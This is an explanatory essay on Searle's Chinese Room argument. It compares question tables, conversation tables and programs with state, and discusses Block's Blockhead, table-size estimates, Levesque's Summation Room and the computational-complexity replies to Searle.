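# Look-up tables, complex mechanisms and simple descriptions in Searle's Chinese Room

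## The room, the rule book and the two questions

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following instructions in English. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the case to argue that no computer understands language merely because it runs a program. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 27 comments from other researchers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's argument has probably been discussed more than any other philosophical argument in cognitive science since the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to count a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a human in typed conversation.

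Some critics of the Chinese Room focus on the instructions. They say many readers picture a look-up table, a long list that pairs each Chinese question with a ready-made answer. They also say that no such list could keep up a real conversation, and that everyday phrases like "slips of paper" hide the machinery that could. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on what Searle put in the room, so it helps to start with his own version of the story.

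### Schank's program and strong AI

Searle had in mind a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale in the 1970s. It answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers weren't in the stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Anyone asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't include that fact. In a companion story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, so the natural answer is yes. Schank's program could handle such questions because it had a "script", a stored representation of the sort of thing people know about restaurants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism.

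Searle did not object to using such software to test psychological hypotheses, a use he called weak AI. His target was strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. Applied to Schank's program, strong AI implies that the machine understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. Searle added in a note that he was not attributing either claim to Schank, who used the word "understand" somewhat loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank wrote in a 1978 paper that SAM understands stories, then explained that by "understand" he meant that it builds a linked causal chain representing what took place. A program could meet that definition without understanding in the literal sense that concerned Searle.

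### Three batches of Chinese

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes, so he imagines himself in the computer's place. The operator, the person in the room, reads English but no Chinese, and could not reliably tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles.

People outside the room hand the operator a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating its symbols with those of the first. A third batch comes with further instructions for connecting its symbols to both earlier batches and choosing which shapes to hand back. The operator can do all this by recognising shapes, and this is all Searle means by calling the symbols "formal". Unknown to the operator, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions. They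 call the shapes they get back answers, and the English rules the program.

In time the operator becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside the room can tell the answers from a native speaker's. For comparison, Searle also gives the same operator stories and questions in English, which the operator answers in the ordinary way. To people outside, the English and Chinese answers are equally good, but the operator understands only the English and doesn't even know that the Chinese stories are about restaurants.

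The device had a precedent in Turing's "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. Turing wrote one for chess in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person following it did not need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stood for moves.

### The argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the reasoning to three lines, which run roughly as follows:

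1. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. The operator could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Premise 1 covers *anything* that runs the program, so a single runner who fails to understand is enough to refute it. Because of the word "thereby", the issue is whether running the program is enough by itself, so an operator who already knew Chinese would prove nothing either way.

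Much of the later dispute depends on the scope of Searle's claim. Strong AI requires only that *some* program would produce understanding. If the operator fails to understand with one particular rule book, an advocate of strong AI can always reply that it was the wrong one. Searle therefore needs the operator to fail with every possible rule book, and he plainly saw this: "I can have any formal program you like, but I still understand nothing." He also said explicitly that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work. He held that it would apply to two other well-known language programs of the period, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU and Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, and to any simulation of human mental life on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

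Premise 2 rests initially on Searle's judgement about the case. It seems "quite obvious" to him that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories. In 1984 he argued more generally that programs are purely syntactic (they deal in the shapes of symbols), minds have semantic contents (their states mean something), and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. This general argument still depends on the room, because Searle offers the thought experiment in support of the last premise.

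### What Searle means by understanding

Critics had already told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that people sometimes have to decide whether the word applies at all. He agreed, but thought this didn't affect his argument, which relies only on clear cases. He understands English stories fully, French ones less well, German ones even less, and Chinese ones not at all. His car and his adding machine understand nothing. Searle treats saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open as a metaphor, which he attributes to our habit of extending our own purposes to our tools. He claims that the programmed computer has zero understanding, in the same sense as the adding machine.

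Searle's clear cases rest on a more technical notion of understanding. To understand a story, in his sense, one must have *intentional* states, the philosophical term for states that are about something, as a belief may be about hamburgers. He asks only whether the system has any beliefs, not whether they are true.

The story of the three batches concerns whether anyone or anything in the room knows what the Chinese means. Whether anything there is conscious is a further question, though Searle later combined the two. By 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as having shown that implementing a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift. It adds that people who reject the link between understanding and consciousness might hold that a program could produce understanding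 without consciousness, or that a robot could be about as conscious as a dog and understand no language. These combinations are not really available on Searle's mature view, since he came to identify genuine intentionality with conscious intentionality, but that is an additional thesis and needs its own defence.

### The systems reply and the memorised rule book

The best-known reply to Searle is that the operator understands nothing but is only part of a larger system, which does understand. Searle heard this at Berkeley and called it the systems reply. It is an objection to the numbered argument's assumption about who runs the program. If the whole room runs it, then the operator's ignorance is only that of a component, much as a computer's processor might know nothing that the computer knows.

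Searle responds by removing the room. He supposes that the operator memorises the rules and the stored symbols, does all the calculations mentally, and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside the operator, who still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. He was embarrassed to give even this much of an answer, because he found it so implausible that a person plus some "bits of paper" could understand what the person does not. His critics have held the phrase "bits of paper" against him ever since.

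Searle also foresaw the reply that the person outdoors contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that the Chinese one understands. He answered that the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding, he argued, is that it has the right inputs and outputs with a program in between, and whether that suffices is the point in dispute. If it did, we would also have to credit the stomach with understanding, since at some level of description it too processes information.

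Several philosophers think the memorisation answer fails. Jack Copeland, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that something inside a person may do what the person cannot. Modules in our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them if asked. So even if the operator doesn't understand Chinese, something inside the operator might. David Cole and Ned Block go further and compare the memoriser to a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head. Cole asks us to imagine questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not be the operator's, and the operator's own height and breakfast would play no part in producing them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, by contrast, has defended Searle's argument and thinks it works against the systems reply in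 particular.

Copeland's logical point seems right. "Nothing here understands" does not follow from "the operator does not understand", even if the operator memorises the rules. But this gap in Searle's reasoning is not evidence that the system does understand. Searle asks for some reason to think it does, beyond good answers and a program, and that demand still needs a reply.

### What is in the rule book

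Searle also gives his fullest inventory of the room in the systems reply. The operator has a large ledger containing the rules, "a lot of scratch paper and pencils for doing calculations", and data banks of Chinese symbols. A look-up table requires no calculation, because it already lists the answer to every question. The scratch paper therefore suggests a procedure in which the operator writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps. Schank's program, which was Searle's starting point, also suggests such a procedure, since it used its restaurant script to supply what the stories left out.

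The 1980 paper never specifies a look-up table. It uses the verb "looks up" once in connection with the program, in a variant where the operator looks up which valves to turn in a system of water pipes. Even there, the pipes represent the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain, and the answer comes out only after the operator has turned all the right valves.

Searle's own wording helps explain why people picture a look-up table, though. His rules "correlate" one set of symbols with another, and "squoggle squoggle" after "squiggle squiggle" sounds like an entry in a list. In his 1990 retelling, quoted in an MIT course handout, the room holds baskets full of symbols and a rule book for "matching" Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. Other people's retellings go further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's careful summary has Searle working alone with his "pad of paper and lookup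 table", although he never put a look-up table in the room.

Searle did not rule out a look-up table either. "Any formal program you like" includes conversation tables, which list a reply for every possible conversation so far, as well as a simulation of a whole brain. He left the design open on purpose, because his conclusion was supposed to hold for all designs. His story begins with a program that could answer a few questions about restaurants. Then, in a single sentence about practice and good programmers, it moves to a program whose answers pass for a native speaker's. He doesn't describe what the rule book for this second program would have to contain, and he perhaps had less reason to leave that open.

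### Mechanism and wording

The complaint about look-up tables conflates two questions. The first is whether a different kind of rule book, or a far more complicated one, would change the verdict that nothing in the room understands Chinese. The second is whether Searle's descriptions lead readers to imagine the wrong kind of rule book.

Suppose the wording does mislead. A reader pictures a list, judges that a list understands nothing, and then learns that the rule book is really a vast program with a working memory and a great deal of stored knowledge. The reader may now change sides, or may see only more symbol-shuffling in the better description and keep the same verdict. The first judgement was based on a wrong picture of the room, but its conclusion may still be correct.

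Suppose instead that mechanism does matter, so that a look-up table would understand nothing while some other program would understand Chinese. Searle's phrasing still might not have deceived anyone, because a person can picture a complicated program accurately and draw the wrong conclusion about it. Searle thanks Schank, Winograd and the AI researcher Robert Wilensky for discussing the paper with him, so he is unlikely to have thought their programs were lists of questions and answers.

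The two questions also call for different evidence. How readers picture the room, and whether their verdicts change with the description, is a psychological question that one could in principle answer by asking them. A survey of readers cannot settle whether a given mechanism would understand, because that depends on what understanding requires. Both questions bear on premise 2, which is initially supported by how obvious it seems that the operator's work involves no understanding of Chinese. If this seems obvious because of the phrasing, the premise loses that support. The premise could still be true, and a critic who wants to show that it is false or leaves something out has to say what sort of rule book would make the difference and why.

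## Look-up tables and programs that work answers out

Searle left the design of the rule book open. Suppose someone outside the room asks in Chinese, "Where did you grow up?", then "Is it cold there?", then "What did I ask before the last one?" A fluent speaker from Harbin might name the city, say that the winters are bitter, and answer the third question with "You asked where I grew up." Whether the operator can do as well depends on how the rule book is designed.

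### One conversation, three rule books

The simplest rule book is a question table, a list of single questions with one reply beside each. The operator finds the shapes that have just come in and copies out the shapes next to them. This works for "Where did you grow up?", but the reply to "Is it cold there?" may not fit, because whoever wrote the table had to choose one reply without knowing where "there" would be. "Bitterly, in winter" works if the questioner has been talking about Harbin, but not Singapore.

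The question table can't give every questioner the right answer to "What did I ask before the last one?" Suppose another questioner asks "Do you play chess?", "Are you any good?" and then the same final question. The right answer is now "You asked whether I play chess." But the table has only one entry for the final question, so both questioners get the same reply, and it is wrong for at least one of them. The author could put "I've forgotten" in that entry, but someone who gives that answer every time won't pass for a native speaker for long. Adding more questions to the table doesn't help, because the operator looks up only the latest question, which is the same in both conversations.

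A conversation table avoids the problem because each entry is a whole conversation up to the latest question. The operator keeps a record of the questions and replies in order and looks for the entry that matches all of them. The entry for the Harbin conversation has "You asked where I grew up" beside it, and the entry for the chess conversation has the other answer. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, use a similar question, "Do you remember what my first question was?" They point out that a bare table can give the right answer only if its entries are conversations rather than sentences. The operator still doesn't work anything out, because both answers were in the book before either conversation began.

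A program with state gets the same answers from a few rules. One rule has the operator copy each incoming question onto the next line of the scratch paper. Another applies when the shapes for "What did I ask before the last one?" arrive. The operator then goes back two lines and copies out what is there, with set changes that turn the question into a report of it. These rules work for Harbin, for chess and for conversations their author never imagined.

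If qₙ is the nth question, rₙ the reply to it and sₙ the state afterwards, the designs come to this:

- question table: rₙ = T(qₙ)
- conversation table: rₙ = T(q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₙ)
- program with state: (rₙ, sₙ) = P(sₙ₋₁, qₙ)

T stands for looking something up in a fixed list and P for carrying out a procedure. An operator with a conversation table also needs some state, the record of the conversation, but only matches that record against the list. An operator with a program may count the lines, rearrange them, combine them with stored facts and keep the result for later.

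In *Arguing with the Chinese Room*, DeBellis identifies Searle's set-up with a finite state machine, a device that moves among a fixed number of conditions as inputs arrive, and objects that it couldn't handle language because it has no memory. The objection doesn't apply to Searle's room, because Searle gave his operator scratch paper. DeBellis also underestimates finite state machines. The paper's own example is a thermostat that turns the heat on below one temperature and leaves it on until the room reaches a higher one. Between those temperatures, whether the heat is on depends on what happened earlier, so the thermostat has a little memory. DeBellis also cites Noam Chomsky's 1957 proof that finite state machines can't parse natural languages. That proof assumes there is no limit to how long or deeply nested a sentence can be, so it doesn't rule out a huge finite state machine that handles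 every conversation up to a fixed length.

### Why a table can match any program

A conversation table can reproduce any deterministic program reply for reply if conversations have limited length. A program is deterministic if the same state and input always lead to the same result. Suppose each message has a maximum length and each conversation has at most N questions. Because the alphabet is finite, there is a finite number M of possible messages. There are therefore at most M + M² + … + Mᴺ sequences of questions, a finite number, though far too large for any real library.

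To make the table, someone starts the program in its initial state, feeds in one of these sequences, and writes down the final reply. They then reset the program and repeat the process for each remaining sequence. Whenever a questioner later types one of the sequences, the table holds the reply the program would have given. The initial state and the first question determine the first reply and the next state. That state and the second question determine the second reply, and so on. The questions so far therefore determine the program's state, so the table doesn't need to record it.

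The construction assumes that the program always finishes and that the questions are its only input. If the program also uses a clock or the day's news, the table's entries must include that input too. A program that uses random numbers is deterministic only if someone fixes the numbers in advance.

A questioner who can only type questions and read replies therefore can't tell the program from its table, however clever the questions are.

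### The table objection to the Turing test

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy saw in 1956 that this is a problem for the Turing test. They imagined a machine with a complete "dictionary" that listed a response to every possible input, given everything that came before it. They observed that this machine would pass the test but wouldn't fit our ordinary idea of thinking. They suggested that a better definition of thinking would have to consider how a machine arrives at its answers, since we distinguish someone who thinks a problem through from someone who has memorised the solution.

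Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* turned the same idea into a full argument. Block used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He argued against the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, but first he improved that view. He removed Turing's human judge, because people are too easily fooled. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, wanted him out of the room while she talked to ELIZA. Judges may also be prejudiced against a machine that thinks well but has an odd style. Block then replaced the disposition to behave intelligently with the *capacity* to do so, so that paralysed people and people who are playing dumb still count. On the improved view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Block also let his opponents assume that they could define "sensible" without relying on the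 idea of intelligence.

Block's machine, which other philosophers later nicknamed Blockhead, is a look-up table of conversations. A large team lists every series of sentences that two people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team writes them for a definite character, such as Block's suggestion of his Aunt Bertha. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The questioner then types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. In another version, the team writes one reply to each possible remark, then one to each possible response to that reply, and the machine follows a single branch of this enormous tree.

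The argument then runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine of this kind, with that capacity, is possible in principle.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not just the capacity to reply sensibly.

Block further concluded that two systems could behave alike in every possible circumstance and yet differ in intelligence because of how they process information. He called this view psychologism. He admitted that he hadn't quite shown that his machine could match a real person's behaviour, but thought this made no difference, since the team could use a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology to write exactly what she would say. The matching construction supports him here, because for any intelligent deterministic program there is a possible table with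 exactly the same replies.

Premise 1 only states the view under attack. Premise 2 requires the machine to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. The one-hour limit isn't essential, since the team could prepare for a test of any given length. Block pointed out that people have limits too, since few could pass a ninety-year test and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one.

That leaves premise 3. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it types a good pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun and put it in. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Any brilliance in the man's games comes from the grandmasters.

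Block says in a note that the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is elementary, and not, as these comparisons suggest, because it echoes other people. An identical machine created by a cosmic accident, with no authors, would be just as unintelligent. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He wishes he could say more about this richness, but he thinks a counterexample can work without a theory, much as one could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without having a better one.

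A determined behaviourist will deny premise 3, and some people do. A reader of *GAZP vs. GLUT*, a discussion of giant look-up tables by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), commented that a big enough table can replace any process, so anyone who accepts that a process can be conscious has to accept that a table can be too. That doesn't follow, because the replacement preserves the replies, and whether the replies are all that matters is the point in dispute.

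Another reader offered an argument that helps Block. Suppose we have a tiny table with only the entries that one particular conversation uses. As long as the questioner keeps to that conversation, the tiny table and the giant one behave identically. If the giant table is conscious, then either the tiny one is too, or entries that nobody consulted make the difference. The same dilemma arises for understanding. But it also arises for programs, because one could strip out every instruction that a given conversation doesn't use. So if the argument works against the table, it also threatens programs, which Block doesn't want. Premise 3 still seems right, but the better reason for it is Block's own, that the machine does so little with what it finds.

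If Block is right, intelligence can't consist in passing a test of behaviour, and passing doesn't guarantee intelligence. Passing may still be good evidence of it, just as a fever gives doctors good reason to look for an infection. Making the test broader doesn't help. Block extends the argument to a robot whose senses have limited resolution, like an eye that sends the brain a grid of black and white dots. Over a limited time there are only finitely many possible series of such pictures, so a robot with the right table could act as a person would in every situation.

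### Why Block could also defend the system

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block was one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle's claim that the room does not understand. This can look inconsistent, because in another debate Block denies that a machine with perfect conversation is intelligent.

The systems reply says that the operator's ignorance leaves open whether the whole system understands. It doesn't imply that every system with good answers understands. Block can therefore say that the operator doesn't understand Chinese with either kind of rule book, and that the system doesn't understand it if the book is a conversation table but may if the book is a suitable program.

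Block says something close to this in another note to the 1981 paper. He claims that some systems in which people shuffle symbols are intelligent, but that others are not, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. One of his examples reverses the languages in Searle's room. A robot has a tiny person in its head who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. Someone asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is. The person works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and makes the robot produce it, without understanding the question or the answer. Block doubts that the robot is thinking.

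Searle would agree with Block about that robot and about the table. They disagree about whether some other program's organisation would make the system understand. Block said he couldn't defend his claim in that paper, and it is a little hard to reconcile with another of his views, that Martians with a very different psychology from ours could be just as intelligent. Presumably the mirroring has to be loose enough to count the Martians as intelligent and strict enough to exclude the robot, but he doesn't say how strict.

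### Where the table came from

Almost every way of filling in a conversation table would produce nonsense, so if a table gives good answers, something must have selected them. Yudkowsky argues that if we trace a table's talk about consciousness back to whatever selected it, we will generally find a conscious mind. One can make the same argument about understanding.

Yudkowsky considers several ways the table could have come about. If someone computed it from a complete description of a human brain, the table passes on what that mind would say, as a mobile phone passes on a caller's words. If someone generated tables at random and picked out a good one, the picking required a grasp of good conversation. If a philosopher merely stipulates that a random table is good, the philosopher's own mind supplies the answers when we imagine the table's replies. If a good table did turn up by pure chance,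 he thinks it wouldn't be conscious.

So he agrees with Block about the table and adds a claim about its history. For a table that Block's team writes, the claim is true, since its members know the language. But the comparison with a phone isn't quite right. Block considers a similar comparison, with a two-way radio, and notices that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering it, while the people who wrote the table don't hear it and may all be dead by the time anyone types it. They once understood a sentence like the questioner's, but that doesn't mean anyone understands the question when the questioner asks it.

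The argument is less useful against Searle if the table was made by running a program through every possible conversation, because the table's replies can then be traced back to the program. Whether they can be traced back to any understanding depends on whether the program understood, which Searle denies. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues for a ground rule that no group of sentient beings may create the table by acting out all the possible responses. This seems sensible if the question is about the table itself, because otherwise the replies can come from minds that the table lacks.

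One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why the same reasoning wouldn't place an AI's consciousness in the process that created the AI. Block had already answered a similar objection about intelligence. People who build an intelligent machine would presumably give it ways of learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it shows in using them is its own, whereas people who write a look-up table have to choose each reply themselves. Block's answer is good, but it depends on what happens during the conversation. Another reader observed that human minds came from evolution, which had no mind behind it, so tracing consciousness to its origin doesn't always lead to an earlier consciousness.

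Block's accidental table could be identical, page for page, to one that a team of Chinese speakers wrote, and the operator would do the same things with both. People who think that a word's reference depends on its causal history might say that the symbols in the accidental table don't refer to anything. But that wouldn't show that searching the speakers' table amounts to understanding Chinese.

### Levers instead of a book

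The rule book could be a mechanical computer instead of a book. Charles Babbage described a general-purpose one, the Analytical Engine, in 1837, and Konrad Zuse completed the Z1, a purely mechanical digital computer, in 1938. Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, reduced the parts to stiff bars and the pivots that join them. They showed how the pieces would fit together, but had not built a working computer this way.

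They start with a parallelogram of bars that can stand upright, which means 0, or lean to one side, which means 1. Two parallelograms with a bar between them make a "lock". While both stand upright, the connecting bar is parallel to the side bars of each, and either parallelogram can move. When one leans, the connecting bar tilts with it and is no longer parallel to the side bars of the other, so the other parallelogram jams. At most one of them can therefore be at 1.

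The other component is a "balance", a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle. If something holds one end still, a push on the middle moves the other end. With a lock at each end, an input can control where the next push goes by jamming one side, so that the push travels down the free side.

A larger arrangement of locks and balances makes a NAND gate, which gives 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Engineers can build every other logical operation out of NAND gates. The design uses two bars for each bit, one that moves to signal 0 and one that moves to signal 1. The inputs set the locks, then a regular push from a clock mechanism passes through the balances and moves one of the two output bars. Merkle and colleagues also design a device that adds two binary digits and a carry, and they chain eight of these to add longer numbers.

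These gates have the same limitation as the question table. Their output depends only on the present input, and it returns to zero when the input and the clock do. A typewriter is similar, since its linkages connect each key to its own letter whatever the typist typed before.

Merkle and colleagues build memory by connecting locks and balances into a chain of cells. An input sets the locks at the front of a cell, but nothing reaches the output until the clock pushes the cell's balance. The output then sets the locks at the front of the next cell, and a later push moves the bit along again. The first cell can return to zero while the second still holds the bit. With a four-stage clock, a chain of four cells can keep one bit in circulation, because at least one cell always holds it. Combining such chains with gates gives a machine whose next state depends on its input and its present state,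 as in the formula for a program with state.

Enough levers could therefore implement any of the three rule books. They could store a list of conversations, or record the questions and count back two places. In the dialogue in Yudkowsky's post, a functionalist (someone who holds that mental states depend on the causal roles of a system's parts) makes a similar point, that a system of levers could be conscious but the look-up table has the wrong pattern of them. Searle would deny that a system of levers could be conscious. If his operator turned a crank to drive the clock, Searle could argue, as he did about the valves on his water pipes, that the operator learns no Chinese. That would be true whether the levers held a conversation table or a program with state.

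## How large the table would be, and whether that matters

A conversation table can match any deterministic program reply for reply, but only if it can be stored, and it would be too large for that. Many of Searle's critics therefore dismiss look-up tables, because they think we can't learn anything about understanding from a table that can't exist. Whether the table's size supports their argument depends on what they want to prove.

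### Counting the entries

Suppose the people outside the room use 3,000 different Chinese characters, roughly enough for everyday reading. They can write 3,000 messages of one character, 9 million of two characters, and 3,000ⁿ of n characters:

| Characters in the message | Possible messages |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10³⁴ |
| 23 | 9.4 × 10⁷⁹ |
| 46 | 8.9 × 10¹⁵⁹ |

A common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸⁰. A question table with an entry for every possible message of 23 characters, about the length of one sentence, would have about as many entries. A conversation table has to cover everything the questioner has written so far, so doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of entries. Ten questions of 23 characters each make about 10⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences.

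Nearly all these messages are gibberish, and the table's author could leave them out. The operator would then give one stock reply, such as "Sorry, what do you mean?", to anything that isn't in the book. But even if only ten of the 3,000 characters could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10⁸⁰ messages of 80 characters, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Leaving out the gibberish therefore only raises the message length at which entries outnumber atoms from one sentence to a few.

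McDermott makes a similar count for English. He lets the questioner type up to 500 characters per turn, which gives about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages. He then restricts the questioner to the 10,000 most common words, a few invented ones and a little punctuation, which leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. He puts the total for fifty turns at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, although multiplying his own figures gives about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

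The author could save far more space by leaving a blank for the operator to fill in, but the book would then be a program with state. In McDermott's example, the questioner says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A true table needs one set of entries for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio, all identical except for the name, while a book with a blank for the name needs only one set.

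Block thought a hybrid of a small table and a bag of such tricks might be physically possible. McDermott replies that nobody has described tricks that would shrink the table enough without doing serious research on language and reasoning. He also points out that if "tricks" just means programming techniques, any program could count as a table plus tricks. McDermott seems right. Block's comparison of the machine to a toaster is convincing because the machine only looks things up, so anyone who relies on that comparison has to accept a full-size table.

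### The Summation Room

Nobody knows what a complete rule book for Chinese would contain, so it is hard to say what an operator would learn from it. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque therefore changed the task to one whose rule books he could describe in full.

Searle answers the systems reply by saying that the operator could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on the book. A book could tell the operator to translate each message into English, think of a reply and translate it back, with the help of a long English–Chinese manual. Anyone who memorised that book would learn Chinese. Such a book is no use to strong AI, because it relies on the operator's English. But the example shows that Searle needs a book that produces fluent Chinese without teaching the language, and Levesque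 argues that no such book exists.

In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their total. Book A is a look-up table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and the twentieth leads to the answer. There are 10¹⁰ possibilities for each of the twenty numbers, so the book has 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the usual estimate. Even with that many atoms, each would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ answers.

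An author could shorten the table by listing each set of numbers only once and having the operator sort the numbers before looking them up. But twenty numbers have only about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so more than 10¹⁸¹ entries would remain.

Book B is closer to a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table that gives a two-digit result for any pair of digits, and four procedures:

1. Look up two digits in the table.
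2. Combine a digit with a three-digit number. For 7 and 158, the operator looks up 7 and 8 and gets 15, looks up 1 and 5 and gets 06, then looks up 1 and 0 and gets 01. The last digits of these results, in reverse order, make 165.
3. Repeat the second procedure down a column of twenty digits.
4. Work through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each column's result and carrying the rest to the next column.

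The whole task takes 600 look-ups in a table of 100 entries. Book B gives the same answers as Book A.

Levesque thinks the operator with Book A isn't adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer is. The operator with Book B is adding, and someone who memorises Book B has learned how to add lists of this kind. The operator may not realise this, since the book needn't mention numbers and could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols. Levesque's analogy is that if Bob speaks French, and French is Alice's first language, then Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, whether or not he knows it is hers.

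Levesque also considers a Book C, whose operator has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The device needs 10²⁰ entries, which he thought was at the limit of what people could build in 2009. The operator uses it repeatedly, keeping track of the carries. Levesque counts this as addition too, with ten-digit blocks in place of single digits. But he wouldn't say that someone who used the device once, to sum two numbers, was adding, because a single look-up doesn't suggest how to deal with a longer list. So he looks for a general method that the operator could easily extend to any list of numbers, whether or not it uses a large table.

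Levesque concludes that no book that could exist would let the operator produce the twenty-number sums without adding. Since the answers won't fit in a table, the operator has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If a procedure does this for every list and uses no other source of information, Levesque calls it addition, however strange it looks. He mentions a multiplication method from 1962 that is much faster than the one children learn and works quite differently, but is still multiplication.

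His conclusion about addition is convincing. For Chinese, he admits that we "can only wave our hands" about the rule book, and he argues by comparison. An unrestricted conversation is far more complicated than a twelve-digit reply to a 200-digit message, so he asks why we should think anyone could fake the conversation if nobody can fake the sums.

The comparison is good evidence that the rule book isn't a look-up table, but it doesn't show that the operator would understand Chinese. People can add without knowing what the symbols stand for, as Levesque's disguised version of Book B shows, and Searle's operator is supposed to be in the same position with Chinese. To understand the story about the hamburger, in Searle's sense, the operator needs beliefs about hamburgers. Levesque says at the start that he won't distinguish knowing how to speak a language from understanding what people say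 in it, but Searle's argument depends on that distinction. Searle could agree that the memoriser has learned to produce excellent Chinese and still deny that the memoriser knows what any of it means. Levesque would have to show that every workable book for Chinese teaches the meanings along with the replies. The addition example doesn't support that claim, because Book B works without teaching any meanings.

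### Growth and what it shows

The contrast between Book A and Book B illustrates a distinction from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time, memory and other resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, n. Polynomial growth, such as n², is usually manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, usually isn't. If n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The size of a conversation table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A program that writes down each question needs only a little more paper each time, although its other calculations may need a lot.

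The problem with the table is storage, since finding an entry would take few steps. An operator who repeatedly halved an ordered list of 10⁸⁰ entries would find the right one after about 266 comparisons.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses the distinction mainly against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that computers can't do everything human mathematicians can. Aaronson supposes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before each decides that the other is conscious. A table of all conversations up to that limit is finite, so a program that passes the Turing test certainly exists in the mathematical sense. Someone who thinks computers can't pass has to argue that every such program needs impossible amounts of time or memory. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for that claim.

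He also describes how other writers have used the distinction against Searle. They agree that a giant table would understand nothing, but say this is irrelevant because no such table could fit in the universe. They think a compact and efficient program would be different, because to explain how it could talk so well with so little storage, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts, learned, reasoned and had much else that we expect to find in a mind. If so, we learn a good deal about a machine we know to be small when it passes the test.

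Aaronson finds this reply "extremely interesting" but declines to endorse it. It would mean that when two systems give identical answers, one might be conscious and the other not, because the first used polynomial resources and the second exponential ones.

Caution is warranted because a growth rate describes how a design behaves as conversations get longer, while an actual test has a fixed length. Aaronson doubts whether the Turing test makes sense for arbitrarily long conversations, since human conversation has limits. He also notes that a program taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, although only the second is polynomial. It would be odd if being polynomial made a system understand.

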